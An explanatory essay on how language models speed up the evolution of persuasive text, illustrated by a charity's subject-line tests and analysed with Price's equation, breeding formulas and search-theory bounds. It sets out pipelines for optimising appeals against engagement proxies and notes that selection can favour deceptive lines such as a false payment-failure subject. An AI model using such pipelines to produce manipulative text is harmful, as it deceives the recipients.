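# How language models speed up the evolution of persuasive text

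## Two ways a persuasive text can improve

Persuasion is changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. Advertisers, campaigners, preachers and fundraisers have long worked on their texts by a loose kind of trial and error. They write several versions, see how people react, keep what works and change it again. Over many rounds, the text adapts to its audience, somewhat as a species adapts to its surroundings. Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and write more of it, can supply new versions with changes that they predict will work. How much this speeds up adaptation and what kind of text results also depend on the rest of the process.

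Suppose a charity that runs a night shelter emails its supporters every week. (All figures in this example are invented.) Its subject line is "Help us keep the shelter open this winter", and 20% of recipients open the message. To find a better line, the charity uses a small program to make nine copies, with words deleted, swapped or replaced at random. The charity sends the original and the nine copies to ten randomly chosen groups of 1,000 supporters, one line per group, and starts from the most-opened line the next week. Most copies are worse than the original, such as "Help us keep the ladder open this winter". Occasionally one is better. "Keep the shelter open this winter" is two words shorter, and that may be enough to raise the open rate by half a percentage point.

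In a second version of the scheme, a language model replaces the random program. Each week the model receives every line the charity has tried, the share of people who opened each one, and an instruction to write nine lines that more people will open. If lines with numbers did well, it can write "30 people, 12 beds, four below zero". The groups, the counting and the rule for keeping the winner stay the same.

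A variant is one of the competing lines. An evaluation is one measurement of one line's opens, and a line's fitness is its share of opens. A round is a full cycle of writing, sending and keeping lines. The variation operator is the procedure that turns old lines into new ones, and the charity's two schemes differ only in this procedure.

### Variation, selection and retention

Evolution in this general sense needs differences between versions (variation), a process that favours some versions over others (selection), and a way to preserve the favoured ones so that later changes build on them (retention). The random program or the language model supplies the variation. Selection comes from supporters opening or ignoring the email, together with the charity's rule about what to keep.

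Retention is easy for text, because a computer copies a sentence without error. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, uses companies to show what happens without accurate copying. Companies differ and the market eliminates the unsuccessful ones, but they don't improve steadily as bred animals or software do, because a successful company can't copy itself faithfully. The language model also uses the failed lines and their scores, which the random program discards.

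The psychologist Donald Campbell applied this scheme to human thought in a 1960 article on blind variation and selective retention. He argued that people who go beyond what they already know have to try things without knowing which will succeed, and then keep the ones that do. In *Without Miracles*, Gary Cziko quotes Campbell's claim that this process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements", and concedes that such a claim can look true by definition. If a discovery counts as new only when nobody knew beforehand that it would work, the search for it must have been partly blind. Cziko answers that wording the idea as a tautology does not make it false, and that evidence could refute other versions of it.

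A variation can be blind without being random. A program that tried every word in the dictionary, in alphabetical order, as the third word of the subject line would not be random, but it would still be blind, because alphabetical order has nothing to do with what supporters like. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) says he once confused the two, and he now treats blindness as a matter of degree. He measures it by *v*, the creator's prior knowledge of how useful a variation will be, which runs from 0 (ignorance) through about 0.5 (an educated guess) to 1 (full expertise). When James Watson tried different ways of pairing the bases of DNA, one of four combinations had to fit, so *v* was about 0.25 for each.

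Simonton then defines how "sighted" a variation is as *p* × *u* × *v*, where *p* is the probability that the idea comes to mind at the outset and *u* is its eventual usefulness. Creativity is (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*). An idea with *p* = 0.5, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.25 on both, so one idea can be partly guided and partly blind. Simonton is writing about individual minds, but the scale works well enough for the charity. A random word swap has a *v* near 0. The language model's lines have a higher *v*, but finding out how much higher requires measurement.

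Campbell may have used "blind" more broadly. The blog essay *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* disputes a reading in which a computer program that follows rules of thumb still varies blindly if the rules might be wrong. By that standard, the language model is blind too, because it can't be certain what supporters will open, so the word doesn't distinguish the charity's two schemes. It is more useful to define blind variation narrowly, as change made without regard to whether it is likely to help. Guided variation is then change that someone or something proposes because it predicts an improvement.

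In reply to the complaint that people seldom guess blindly, Campbell's followers argue that the expectations guiding a guess themselves came from earlier trial and error (*The Principle of Blind Variation*). A language model fits this account rather well, since its predictions about subject lines come from text that people wrote, some of which they kept using because it had worked.

### Guided variation and its failures

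The term "guided variation" comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who gave it a chapter in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). In their models, a person picks up a habit or technique from others, improves it through individual learning and passes the improved version on. *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) explains that the population will move towards whatever individual learning favours even if the next learners have no preference for copying successful people. Guided variation in this pure form involves no selection, but the charity's second scheme combines the two.

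The combination matters because the guide can be wrong. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, simulated groups in which people's own changes favoured an intuitively appealing practice with no benefit, while copying successful people favoured practices that worked. When only the first of these forces acted, every group ended up with the useless practice. Mesoudi suggests that blood-letting, which arose independently in many societies, may be a real example. In experiments, accounts of accidental cuts turned into stories of blood-letting as people retold them. A charity that had a language model rewrite its subject line fifty times without sending any version to supporters would run the same risk. It would end up with the model's idea of a good subject line, with no reactions from supporters to correct it.

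In *Foresight in cultural evolution*, Mesoudi (2007) argues that selection still operates on planned inventions because inventors' predictions can fail. Critics of evolutionary theories of culture hold that the comparison with blind mutation fails because people plan their inventions, but Mesoudi replies that they confuse foresight with clairvoyance. Thomas Edison, for example, meant the phonograph of 1877 for office dictation and opposed its use for music. Penicillin, X-rays and Teflon were discovered by accident. Mesoudi grants that a researcher can pick such examples to suit a thesis, and without a systematic count of inventions they do not settle how common foresight is.

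The history of the violin is better evidence because it rests on measurements of instruments. Between the tenth and eighteenth centuries, the sound holes in violins and their ancestors changed from circles to f-shapes, which let the instruments produce much more sound. Mesoudi reports that the changes were small enough to be explained by errors in workmanship. Makers copied the instruments that happened to sound better. In the early nineteenth century, Savart and Chanot used the science of their day to make large changes to the design, but both of their designs had worse acoustics than the standard one.

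ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019) describes an experiment by Derex and colleagues that found one reason for such failures. Participants tried to improve a simple physical system, and most formed wrong or incomplete theories of it. These theories narrowed what they tried next and kept them from finding better solutions. *Choosing Fitness-Enhancing Innovations Can Be Detrimental under Fluctuating Environments* argues that even picking the most promising changes can backfire when conditions keep shifting, as they might for a charity whose supporters tire of a formula.

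None of this shows that guidance usually fails. Mesoudi's later article, *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021), rejects both the view that cultural variation is all blind and the view that cultural change can't be evolutionary if variation is directed. The violin is also a poor comparison for email, because nobody could see why an f-shaped hole should sound better, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about what makes people open messages. The violin makers' experience becomes less relevant as the model can predict more of the audience's behaviour.

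### Selective and predictive optimisation

Raymond Douglas (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Optimisation*, one that applies to software as well as people. Something that reliably achieves an outcome may be acting on predictions about how to achieve it, or it may be what remained after a long process kept whatever achieved it. A hacker uses prediction to find a way into a secure system, while bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic through selection. The two often mix, as when people breed dogs. Douglas adds that every predictive optimiser originally came from a selective process.

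It helps to know whether prediction or selection improved a text, because the two fail differently. A predictor can pursue its goal in new situations, to the extent that its understanding of the world is right. Selection tends to produce text that works poorly outside the conditions that shaped it. If a charity found its winning subject line by making random changes and keeping whichever version got the most opens in December, it has little reason to expect that line to win in June. Selected text can also be the result of far more trial and error than anyone can see in it, so a stock fundraising phrase that nobody can justify may still deserve some respect.

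Readers of Douglas's post questioned how clear the distinction is. One doubted that gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by many small corrections, counts as selection, since it has no pool of competing candidates. Another answered that it picks among possible small steps. Someone else asked whether prediction is just selection that happens internally. This matters for the charity, because its language model might draft fifty lines and submit only nine. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin found the same problem with the historical rise of portraits whose sitters look straight at the viewer. Whether that change counts as selection or as transformation can depend on whether one follows the portraits or the painters. For persuasive text, a workable boundary is the point at which supporters evaluate a line. Everything before that, including any sifting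 by the model, counts as variation.

One commenter on the post described the closest match to the charity's second scheme, an art contest. The organiser predicts that a contest will turn up good art, the artists predict what will win, and the contest selects from their entries. In the charity's scheme, the charity corresponds to the organiser, its supporters to the contest, and the language model to the artists.

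Whether persuasive text improves more through selection or through an AI's reasoning is an open question. In a comment on AI personas that spread between users, Douglas guesses that selection will continue to produce much of the improvement, because any single AI can reason about only a small part of the possibilities and gets worse feedback than many half-random changes followed by selection. Douglas calls this view tentative and bases it on an analogy with human culture, where people kept food customs that worked without knowing why.

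### What the charity is selecting for

The only standard of a good appeal in the charity's scheme is the number of opens. Opens are a form of engagement, meaning measurable attention such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent, but the charity wants donations. "You won't believe who slept here last night" may raise opens and bring in nothing, while "£9 pays for a bed tonight", if true, may persuade more people to give without getting more of them to open. A closer measure would be the donation link's click-through rate, the share of people shown an item who click on it. But this is still a proxy, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters.

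Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. The email subject line "Your payment has failed", sent to people who have made no payment, would probably get many opens, and it might also bring in money from recipients who hurry to enter their card details. It counts as persuasion because it changes what people do, but it is manipulative because it does so by deceiving them. Opens and donations don't measure deception, so a charity that wants to keep such subject lines out has to check for them separately.

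Checking the writer for bad intentions would not be enough to prevent misleading text. The random program has no intentions, but if one of its word swaps produced a misleading line that people opened, the charity would keep that line under its rule. Douglas similarly argues that even if people become good at screening AI systems for malice and overt deception, selection can still favour sincere beliefs and harmless intentions that happen to spread well.

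### Faster per evaluation, per round or per day

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the random program needs 20 rounds to raise the share of opens from 20% to 25%, with each round testing ten lines and taking one week. The language model needs five rounds. But the charity now tests 40 lines in each round, since new ones take almost no effort to write, and its staff need an extra week to check each batch before it goes out.

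| Unit | Random program | Language model | Gain per unit, in percentage points | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 20 | 5 | 0.25 against 1 | 4 times |
| Days | 140 | 70 | 0.036 against 0.071 | 2 times |
| Evaluations | 200 | 200 | 0.025 against 0.025 | none |

All three answers are correct. The adaptation rate is the gain in fitness per unit of something, such as evaluations or days, and a claim about speed means little without that unit. A charity with a short mailing list cares most about the gain per evaluation, because each evaluation uses up the attention of a thousand supporters. A rival, or a regulator who has to respond to what the charity sends, cares about the gain per day.

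The choice of unit can also affect the interpretation of a theoretical result. Mesoudi's simulations count time steps, which correspond to rounds. In these simulations, selection works faster in larger populations, but individual transformation does not. A larger population also has more variants to assess at every step, so selection would gain less from population size if the simulations counted evaluations instead.

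Machine learning has a well-known version of the same trade. Branwen compares ways of training a program on Cartpole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. PILCO, a method that builds a model of the task and plans with it, can succeed within as few as 10 attempts, while standard methods that learn without such a model can struggle to succeed within 10,000. But PILCO needs so much computation that it cannot run on much harder problems. These results come from machine control and don't measure persuasion, but they show how a predictor can reduce the number of trials in exchange for more computation. In Branwen's more general picture, a slow test that cannot be fooled, such as bankruptcy, corrects a fast predictor that can be. For the charity, the slow test is the weekly send. If it replaces some of those sends with the model's forecasts, it saves days and evaluations, but the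 model's mistakes go uncorrected until the next real send.

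## How guided proposals change the rate of adaptation

The charity's open rate can rise from one week to the next because the charity kept its better lines and dropped the others, or because the new lines are better than the ones they came from. An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates these two effects. With a few added assumptions, it also gives a formula for the charity's expected gain from one round.

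### Selection and transmission

Price's equation is

Δ*z̄* = cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

For the charity, *z* is a line's true open rate, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the average open rate from this week's lines to next week's. The number of descendants, *w*, is how many of next week's lines descend from a given line, scaled to average 1. Biologists call *w* fitness, but I avoid that name because fitness in the charity's scheme means the open rate.

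The selection term, cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when lines with higher open rates have more descendants. The transmission term, E(*w* Δ*z*), is the average difference between new lines and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of descendants.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that four lines have true open rates of 18%, 19%, 20% and 23%, which average 20%. The charity keeps the best line and makes four new ones from it, so *w* is 4 for that line and 0 for the others. The selection term is the kept line's rate minus the average, or 3 percentage points. If random word swaps lower the new lines' open rates by 1 point on average, the transmission term is −1 and next week's average is 22%. If a language model's changes raise them by half a point on average, next week's average is 23.5%. If all four original lines had open rates of 20%, the selection term would be zero whichever one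 the charity kept, because selection depends on differences between variants.

Weighting by descendants excludes distortions that never reach the next generation. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the example of very sick animals that would pass on a trait in distorted form if they reproduced, but never do. An unweighted average would include that distortion. Likewise, it makes no difference how badly a language model would have rewritten the lines that the charity threw away.

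Biologists can often ignore the transmission term. Nettle (2020) explains in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are random with respect to function, so the term is usually about zero and any steady trend implies selection. Most random changes to a subject line that already works make it worse, so its transmission term is negative under blind variation, and selection has to make up the loss before the text improves at all. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this opposition between selective improvement and "transmission decay" as common. Guided variation can make the term positive if the guide's predictions are good enough, and selection and transmission then both improve the text.

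Studies of selection can omit the transmission term. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) simulates how communities come to manage shared resources, and splits the selection term into selection between groups and selection between individuals. The simulated behaviours also mutate, but the analysis leaves out the transmission term because its purpose is to compare the strength of selection at the two levels. For the charity's language model, the transmission term would be the interesting one.

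Nettle uses a simulation to show that a trend can mislead us about what selection favours. It follows 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones. In one version, selection favours simplicity because singers with simpler songs attract more learners. In another, there is no selection because learners choose their teachers at random, but they forget details and fill the gaps with something more predictable. In a third, selection favours complexity because singers with complex songs attract more learners, but the learners simplify what they hear by more than selection can restore. Songs become simpler in all three versions, and the graphs of average complexity look almost identical.

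So the charity can't judge its model by a rising open rate. A positive transmission term isn't enough either. *Price's equation made clear* points out that "transmission" covers every change that selection did not cause, so if supporters open more email in December than in November, that increase counts as transmission too. To isolate the model's contribution, the charity would have to send new lines and their parents in the same week.

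Eriksson and Coultas, whose work Nettle cites, separated the two effects for one kind of text, disgusting stories. They measured both what people chose to read and how people changed a story when they passed it on, and both favoured disgust. A language model that has learned from such retellings might also favour disgust, as readers do.

### The expected gain from one round

Price's equation is an accounting identity. It exactly describes a change that has already happened, but it can't predict the next one without assumptions about how good the new lines are and how well the charity can measure their quality.

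Assume the charity makes *k* new lines from the current one. Their true open rates follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with a mean that differs from the current line's true rate by *m* and a standard deviation of *s*. The charity sees only each line's measured open rate, which is the true rate plus normally distributed noise. Across the new lines, the correlation between measured and true rates is *r*. The charity adopts the new line with the highest measured rate.

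If measurement were exact, the winner would on average lie *E*(*k*) standard deviations above the mean of the new lines, where *E*(*k*) is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two lines, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With noise, the winner leads by *E*(*k*) standard deviations in the measured rates, but part of that lead is luck. Under these assumptions, a line that measures one standard deviation above the average is truly only *r* standard deviations above it. The winner's true lead over the other new lines is therefore *r* × *s* × *E*(*k*), and the expected gain over the old line is

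gain per round = *m* + *r* × *s* × *E*(*k*)

Here *m* is the transmission term, and the rest is the selection term that the charity can expect on average.

Plant breeders use a similar formula. *In pursuit of a better world*, an article on crop improvement, gives the gain per year as selection intensity times accuracy times genetic standard deviation, divided by the years between cycles. Intensity corresponds to *E*(*k*), accuracy to *r* and the standard deviation to *s*. The breeders' formula has no term corresponding to *m* because they don't expect mutation to improve their crops. The article also warns that progress in one trait may reduce progress in another, as with yield and pest resistance, much as getting more opens may reduce donations to the charity.

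The same four quantities appear in research on how groups come up with product ideas. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, argue that the quality of the best idea a group picks depends on the average quality of its ideas, their number, their variance and the group's ability to tell good ones from bad. They remark that most innovators would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea than 100 merely good ones, a preference that makes sense only if they can find the outstanding one. In their experiment, people who worked alone before meeting produced about three times as many ideas per unit of time as people who worked together throughout, and the ideas were better on average. Both kinds of group judged their own ideas poorly. Ideas that built on an earlier idea were worse on average than the rest, so a thoughtful change to existing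 material doesn't guarantee a favourable *m*.

The table below applies the formula to ten new lines, with one unit equal to one percentage point of open rate. The values are illustrative, not measured. The blind operator's lines are half a point worse than the original on average. The guided operator's lines are as good as the original on average, which is a modest assumption for an operator meant to improve the line. The guided but narrow operator's lines are also as good as the original on average, but they differ from one another only half as much.

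| Proposals (illustrative) | *m* | *s* | Gain per round, exact measurement | Gain per round, noisy measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | −0.5 | 1 | 1.04 | −0.04 (*r* = 0.3) |
| Guided | 0 | 1 | 1.54 | 0.46 (*r* = 0.3) |
| Guided but narrow | 0 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.12 (*r* ≈ 0.16) |

Guidance adds half a point in both columns, but this matters far more in the noisy one. With exact measurement, the blind scheme still makes good progress and could match the guided scheme by testing about 30 lines in each round instead of ten. With *r* = 0.3 (roughly what groups of 160 supporters would give at a 20% open rate), the blind scheme goes slightly backwards. To match ten guided lines, the charity would have to test nearly 900 random ones, about 90 times as many, each on a group of the same size. The difference arises because *E*(*k*) grows so slowly that testing more lines does little to make up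 for a lower average when the charity can hardly tell which line is best.

The formula assumes that the charity always moves to one of the new lines. In the original scheme, the charity also retests the old line and may keep it. Retesting prevents a loss when measurement is exact, but it helps very little with *r* = 0.3, because the noise hides the old line's half-point advantage too.

### When proposals are too alike

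The narrow operator in the table does worse than blind search when measurement is exact, with a gain of 0.77 against 1.04. It avoids bad lines, but it also rarely produces the excellent lines that an accurate test would find. When measurement is noisy, it does better than blind search, with a gain of 0.12 against −0.04. On these numbers, the two schemes have equal gains when *r* for the blind lines is about 0.45.

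When measurements are noisy, a narrower spread of lines reduces the gain from selection in two ways. There is less to gain from picking the best line, and the lines are harder to tell apart, so *r* falls along with *s*. When noise is much larger than the true differences, the selection term shrinks roughly with the square of *s*. Halving the spread cuts the guided gain from 0.46 to 0.12, almost to a quarter.

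There is some evidence that language models are narrow in this sense, although it comes from computer programs, not persuasive text. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked language models to change a small program repeatedly, and accepted every valid change whether or not it was an improvement. The programs steered an agent around a grid, using a simple language with a few commands and sensors. One experiment used 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, with 300 changes in each chain. In 87% of chains, more than 93% of changes led back to a structure that had already appeared. Most of the variation consisted of small substitutions within the same few templates, such as turning left instead of right. A conventional operator that replaced random parts of the program did not converge to a comparable degree.

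English allows far more variation than that language, and the models in this experiment received no scores that might have steered them elsewhere. Even so, the charity should worry about getting the English equivalent, which would be nine lines that use the same construction with a different number in each.

More variety doesn't always help. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) examined why some models do better than others in guided evolutionary search. It found that the strong ones act as "effective local refiners", making small changes that tend to help, and that novelty by itself does not explain their success. Both findings fit the formula, since a narrow operator can compensate with a better average. In the table's exact-measurement column, the narrow operator would overtake blind search if its lines were on average 0.27 points better than the original. Asking a model for wilder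 lines raises *s*, but it may also lower *m* enough to outweigh the benefit of the extra spread.

### Two theoretical extremes

The six values rest on an assumption about how good the guide is. For problems much simpler than text, computer scientists have worked out what is possible at the extremes, from no knowledge to nearly perfect use of every score. Their standard example is OneMax, in which a hidden string has *n* bits, each 0 or 1, and a guess scores the number of bits it gets right. For the charity, this would be like writing a line by making 100 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a number, where each choice has one right answer and every right answer adds the same amount.

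Lehre and Witt (2010), in *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation*, precisely defined an operator that uses no information about the problem. Their "unbiased" operator treats all positions alike and has no preference between 0 and 1, so all strings the same number of changes away from the parent are equally likely. They proved that any search using such an operator on one parent at a time needs at least on the order of *n* log *n* evaluations to find a unique best string, however it chooses which parent to change. This bound holds even if the search's designer already knows the best string, because an unbiased operator can't be designed to favor it.

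Their proof establishes how the number of evaluations grows with *n*, and later work made the result more precise. *Optimal Parameter Choices via Precise Black-Box Analysis* (2018) sought the exact number of evaluations that the best unbiased mutation needs on OneMax. Doerr (2018) gives that result in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, along with evaluation counts for other strategies. The counts below come from putting *n* = 100 into the formulas. They are rough because several of the formulas are accurate only for very long strings.

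| Strategy on OneMax | Evaluations, as a formula | For 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Flip each bit with probability 1/*n*, keep the new string unless it is worse | about *e* × *n* × ln *n* | 1,250 |
| Flip one random bit, keep the new string unless it is worse | about *n* × ln(*n*/2) + 0.58*n* | 450 |
| Best possible unbiased mutation | about *n* × ln *n* − 0.26*n* | 435 |
| Flip each bit once, in order | at most *n* + 1 | 101 |
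| Best possible strategy | *n*/log₂ *n* to 2*n*/log₂ *n* | 15 to 30 |

The simplest mutation scheme needs some 40 to 80 times as many scores as the best possible strategy. The best strategy uses all the information in every score, including the bad ones, while the mutation scheme uses only whether the latest string beat its parent. The guesses themselves don't have to be better. Erdős and Rényi showed in the 1960s that a batch of completely random strings is enough, because each score rules out some possibilities for the hidden string until only one remains. A score between 0 and 100 carries at most about 6.7 bits of information, so identifying 100 unknown bits takes at least 15 scores. The charity's language model sees every earlier score, so it could in principle make some of this saving.

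Flipping the bits in order uses no information about which flips will help, but it takes less than a quarter as many evaluations as the best unbiased mutation because it never tries the same position twice. Part of any advantage a language model shows over random word swaps might therefore come from keeping track of past attempts, which a simple program can also do.

OneMax also shows how the average change, *m*, falls as a text improves. With 50 of 100 bits right, a random flip is as likely to help as to harm. With 90 right, nine flips in ten do harm, and the average change is −0.8. Finding the last wrong bit takes an average of 100 random flips. A guide that corrected a wrong bit with half its flips would get from a random string to the answer in about 100 evaluations. Most of its advantage over random flips would come near the end, provided it could still find mistakes in a nearly perfect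 string.

The search can't be shortened this way when scores carry no information. Doerr includes a problem called Needle, in which one string scores 1 and every other string scores 0. Without knowledge from outside the search, the best strategy is to try each string at most once, which takes about 6 × 10²⁹ evaluations on average for 100-bit strings.

The other well-studied extreme concerns quantities that vary smoothly, such as the settings of a machine. In *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, Nesterov (2011) analysed a method that has no access to the gradient, the direction in which a function changes fastest. The method picks a random direction, measures how the function changes along it and takes a step proportional to that change. For smooth, bowl-shaped functions of *d* variables, it needs at most about *d* times as many steps as a method that follows the gradient.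 For functions with kinks, the factor can rise to *d*² if the method has to estimate slopes from pairs of nearby measurements.

With 100 variables, knowing the direction can reduce the number of steps by a factor of up to about 100. A programmer who has the function's formula can compute the whole gradient with at most about four times the computation needed to evaluate the function once. But someone who can only take measurements has to vary each of the 100 variables separately, which takes about 100 evaluations and cancels the saving. The charity has no formula for how its supporters respond, so a language model is useful to the extent that it can suggest a direction without the charity sending any emails.

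### Why text fits neither case

The effect of a word in a subject line depends on the words around it. "Tonight" may help a line about beds and spoil one about an annual report, whereas each bit in OneMax adds to the score independently of the others. Many different subject lines may also work about equally well, while OneMax has only one best string. That makes the search easier than OneMax in one respect, but random changes to text are more destructive than flipped bits because most of them produce nonsense.

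Gradient methods fit no better. No wording lies halfway between "winter" and "tonight", so a small change in wording doesn't reliably produce a small change in opens. The charity can reach a line that no single edit improves, even though a completely different appeal would do much better. This cannot happen on Nesterov's bowl-shaped functions. Both comparisons also count exact evaluations, whereas the charity's are noisy, and its supporters' tastes may shift before it has finished.

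The factors of 40 to 80 and of up to 100 are therefore not forecasts for persuasive text. They show that guidance can help more when there are more things to get wrong, so a long fundraising letter might gain more from good guidance than a six-word subject line. A language model gives more guidance than an unbiased operator and less than a gradient, but how much can only be measured by direct comparison.

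### Dividing a budget between drafting, editing and combining

A language model can edit last week's winner, write a new line from scratch, or merge the strengths of two old lines. Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, call these operations mutation, generation and recombination, and offer a theory of how to divide a limited budget among them. Each operation has a cost and produces one candidate, and the aim is to get the best possible candidate within the budget. Earlier theory could treat the operations as almost free, but calls to a language model cost money. The charity's budget would also have to cover the supporters needed to test each line.

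In the simplest case, a candidate's quality is a single number. Generation draws that number from a standard normal distribution. Mutation multiplies the parent's quality by *μ* and adds normal noise with standard deviation *σ*. Recombination adds *λ*₁ times one parent's quality to *λ*₂ times the other's, plus noise with standard deviation *τ*. The outcome depends on α, the smallest of 1, (1 − *μ*)/*σ* and (1 − *λ*₁ − *λ*₂)/*τ*.

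When α is positive, changes reduce a good candidate's lead, and the best quality grows only as √(2 ln *b*)/α, where *b* is the budget. With α = 1, the best quality is about 3.0 for a budget of 100 and about 4.3 for a budget of 10,000. When α is zero, at least one operation preserves the parents' quality on average, and the best quality grows in proportion to the budget. When α is negative, an operation amplifies quality, and growth is exponential.

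Bit flips in OneMax reduce a lead in the same way. On average, a random flip removes 2% of a 100-bit string's lead over a random string, which is why progress slows down. The guided operator in the table of illustrative gains, with *m* = 0, corresponds to steady growth. Exponential growth would require an operator that makes bigger improvements to better text. Even if a model managed this for a few rounds, such growth could not last long, because an open rate can't exceed 100%.

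Brandenberger and colleagues also construct a problem in which a search needs all three operations. A candidate is a point on a plane, and the score peaks sharply at one place. Generation usually produces the same starting point but occasionally produces a different one. Recombination produces the midpoint of two candidates and is the only way to reach the right horizontal position. Mutation is the only way to move up to the peak. Any strategy that gets within 10% of the best achievable score must, at least half the time, make substantial use of all three. They designed the problem to have this property, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. A charity might face a similar problem if its best line needed an unusual opening idea, a phrase from an older appeal and a final trim.

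Their most striking result is that keeping fewer candidates can greatly increase the number of queries a search needs. In their parity problem, each candidate is a clue about a hidden string of *n* bits, combining two clues gives another valid clue, and a partial answer earns no score. Combining clues adds no new information, so a search that keeps few of them has to rely on luck. With room for *w* clues, the number of queries needed is *w* + 2^(*n* − *w*), up to a constant factor. For a 20-bit string, this formula gives about 20 queries with room for 20 clues, about 1,000 with room for ten and about 33,000 with room for five.

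Subject lines do earn partial scores, so keeping too few should do much less harm. But the charity's rule of starting each week from a single winner has the same weakness, because a losing line may contain a phrase that a later line needs. The language model can recover that phrase only because the charity also sends it the losing lines.

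## How a language model proposes new variants

Each week the charity chooses which old lines to show the language model, what to ask for, and which new lines to discard before supporters see them. These choices affect the average quality of the new lines and how much they differ from one another.

### One round, step by step

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tries to improve the text of advertisements. A person writes the first version, and a language model writes five variants meant to do better. A second model ranks the five. Meta trained this ranker on past A/B tests, which show versions to randomly chosen groups and compare their reactions. The language model receives the ranked list and writes five more variants to beat the top one, and the ranker orders all ten. Meta runs this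 process several times in parallel, and people review the best variant from each run before Meta tests on real users. The charity's scheme has no ranker, because its model receives real open rates.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a system that evolves computer programs. The system tests programs, stores them in an archive and picks one as the parent. It can favour programs with high scores and few descendants. The prompt contains the parent, its scores, any written feedback on how it ran, and several other programs, some top performers and some chosen at random. The language model then makes a targeted edit, rewrites the whole program or combines two programs.

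If the output breaks a rule, for instance by altering code that has to stay the same, the model gets an error message and tries again. To catch near-duplicates, the system turns each program into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares it with the embeddings of earlier programs. When the similarity exceeds 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, another model checks whether the new program is meaningfully different. The system runs the programs that pass and stores them with their scores and feedback. Every few rounds, a model summarises what has worked and adds its recommendations to later prompts.

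For the charity, an invalid line might be too long for a phone screen or promise something untrue. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a similar filter, which removes candidates that break business rules or gives them zero fitness before selection. In *A Toolbox for Improving Evolutionary Prompt Search* (2025), Grießhaber, Kimmich and colleagues have a second model check whether each output follows its instructions, and allow up to three attempts. Filtering uses computation but none of the supporters' attention, so the charity can be strict as long as the filters rarely reject a good line.

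### Rewriting one text

With the simplest operator, the model receives a single parent and produces a changed version. Gurkan and colleagues trace this line of research to *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022), which used a small model trained on programmers' edits to code, each paired with a short message describing its purpose. Given a program and a message such as "Fixed bugs", the model could propose an edit.

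Lehman and colleagues compared a language model with random mutation at repairing a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs, first misnaming the four variables one at a time and then changing the two to a three. A single mutation had to fix every bug. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as they added bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The language model was able to fix all five, and its success rate dropped only with the fifth, which was a different kind of bug.

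Random mutation makes each repair independently, so if the chance of one repair were 1 in 20 (an illustrative figure), the chance of making five at once would be 1 in 3.2 million. If a partly repaired program scores no better than a broken one, selection can't preserve the repairs one at a time, as it can in OneMax.

English has many such coupled changes. Suppose the charity wants to change "She has nowhere to sleep tonight" to "They have nowhere to sleep tonight". Changing only "She" or only "has" produces a grammatical mistake, which would probably put supporters off. A program that replaces one random word with another from a list of 10,000 has a 1 in 60,000 chance of making each change. If it replaces two words at a time, its chance of making both changes is 1 in 1.5 billion. A language model easily makes both because people usually write "they have".

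The comparison was not entirely even, because only the language model could use a comment in the code that described what the function should do. However, Lehman and colleagues gave random mutation its best chance by restricting it to the kind of substitution that the repairs needed. The larger difficulty in applying the result to persuasion is that a bug has a known correction and an unopened email doesn't. The experiment shows that a language model can change several things at once and still produce something that works. This ability makes the average change, *m*, in the formula for the gain per round much less negative, but it doesn't show that the model can predict what supporters will like.

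The instruction can also control the size of the change. In their main experiment, which evolved simulated walking robots, Lehman and colleagues chose at random among three messages, one of which asked for a small change. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) trained a model to make mutations of low, medium or high strength on request, and the requested strength systematically changed what the edits contained.

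### Combining several texts

Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Model Crossover* that an operator can work without any instruction. They list several parents, one per line, and the language model continues the list. They then split the output into lines, discard any invalid text and treat the rest as new variants. The model gets no scores either, but the parents still indicate what kind of text scores well because selection has already removed weaker texts. In a test on short strings of 0s and 1s, the model produced the most new strings when given four parents. With five, it more often copied one of them exactly.

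They also tried the method on English sentences. The search started from three gloomy quotations, such as Homer Simpson's advice never to try, and had to make each one sound more positive without moving far from the original. A sentiment classifier, not human readers, scored the sentences. The search kept the best sentence in each of 30 bands of distance from the original and drew its next parents from these. Each run used 2,500 evaluations. For comparison, the same model wrote 2,500 sentences using only the original quotations as parents. Using the better sentences as parents gave higher total scores for all three quotations.

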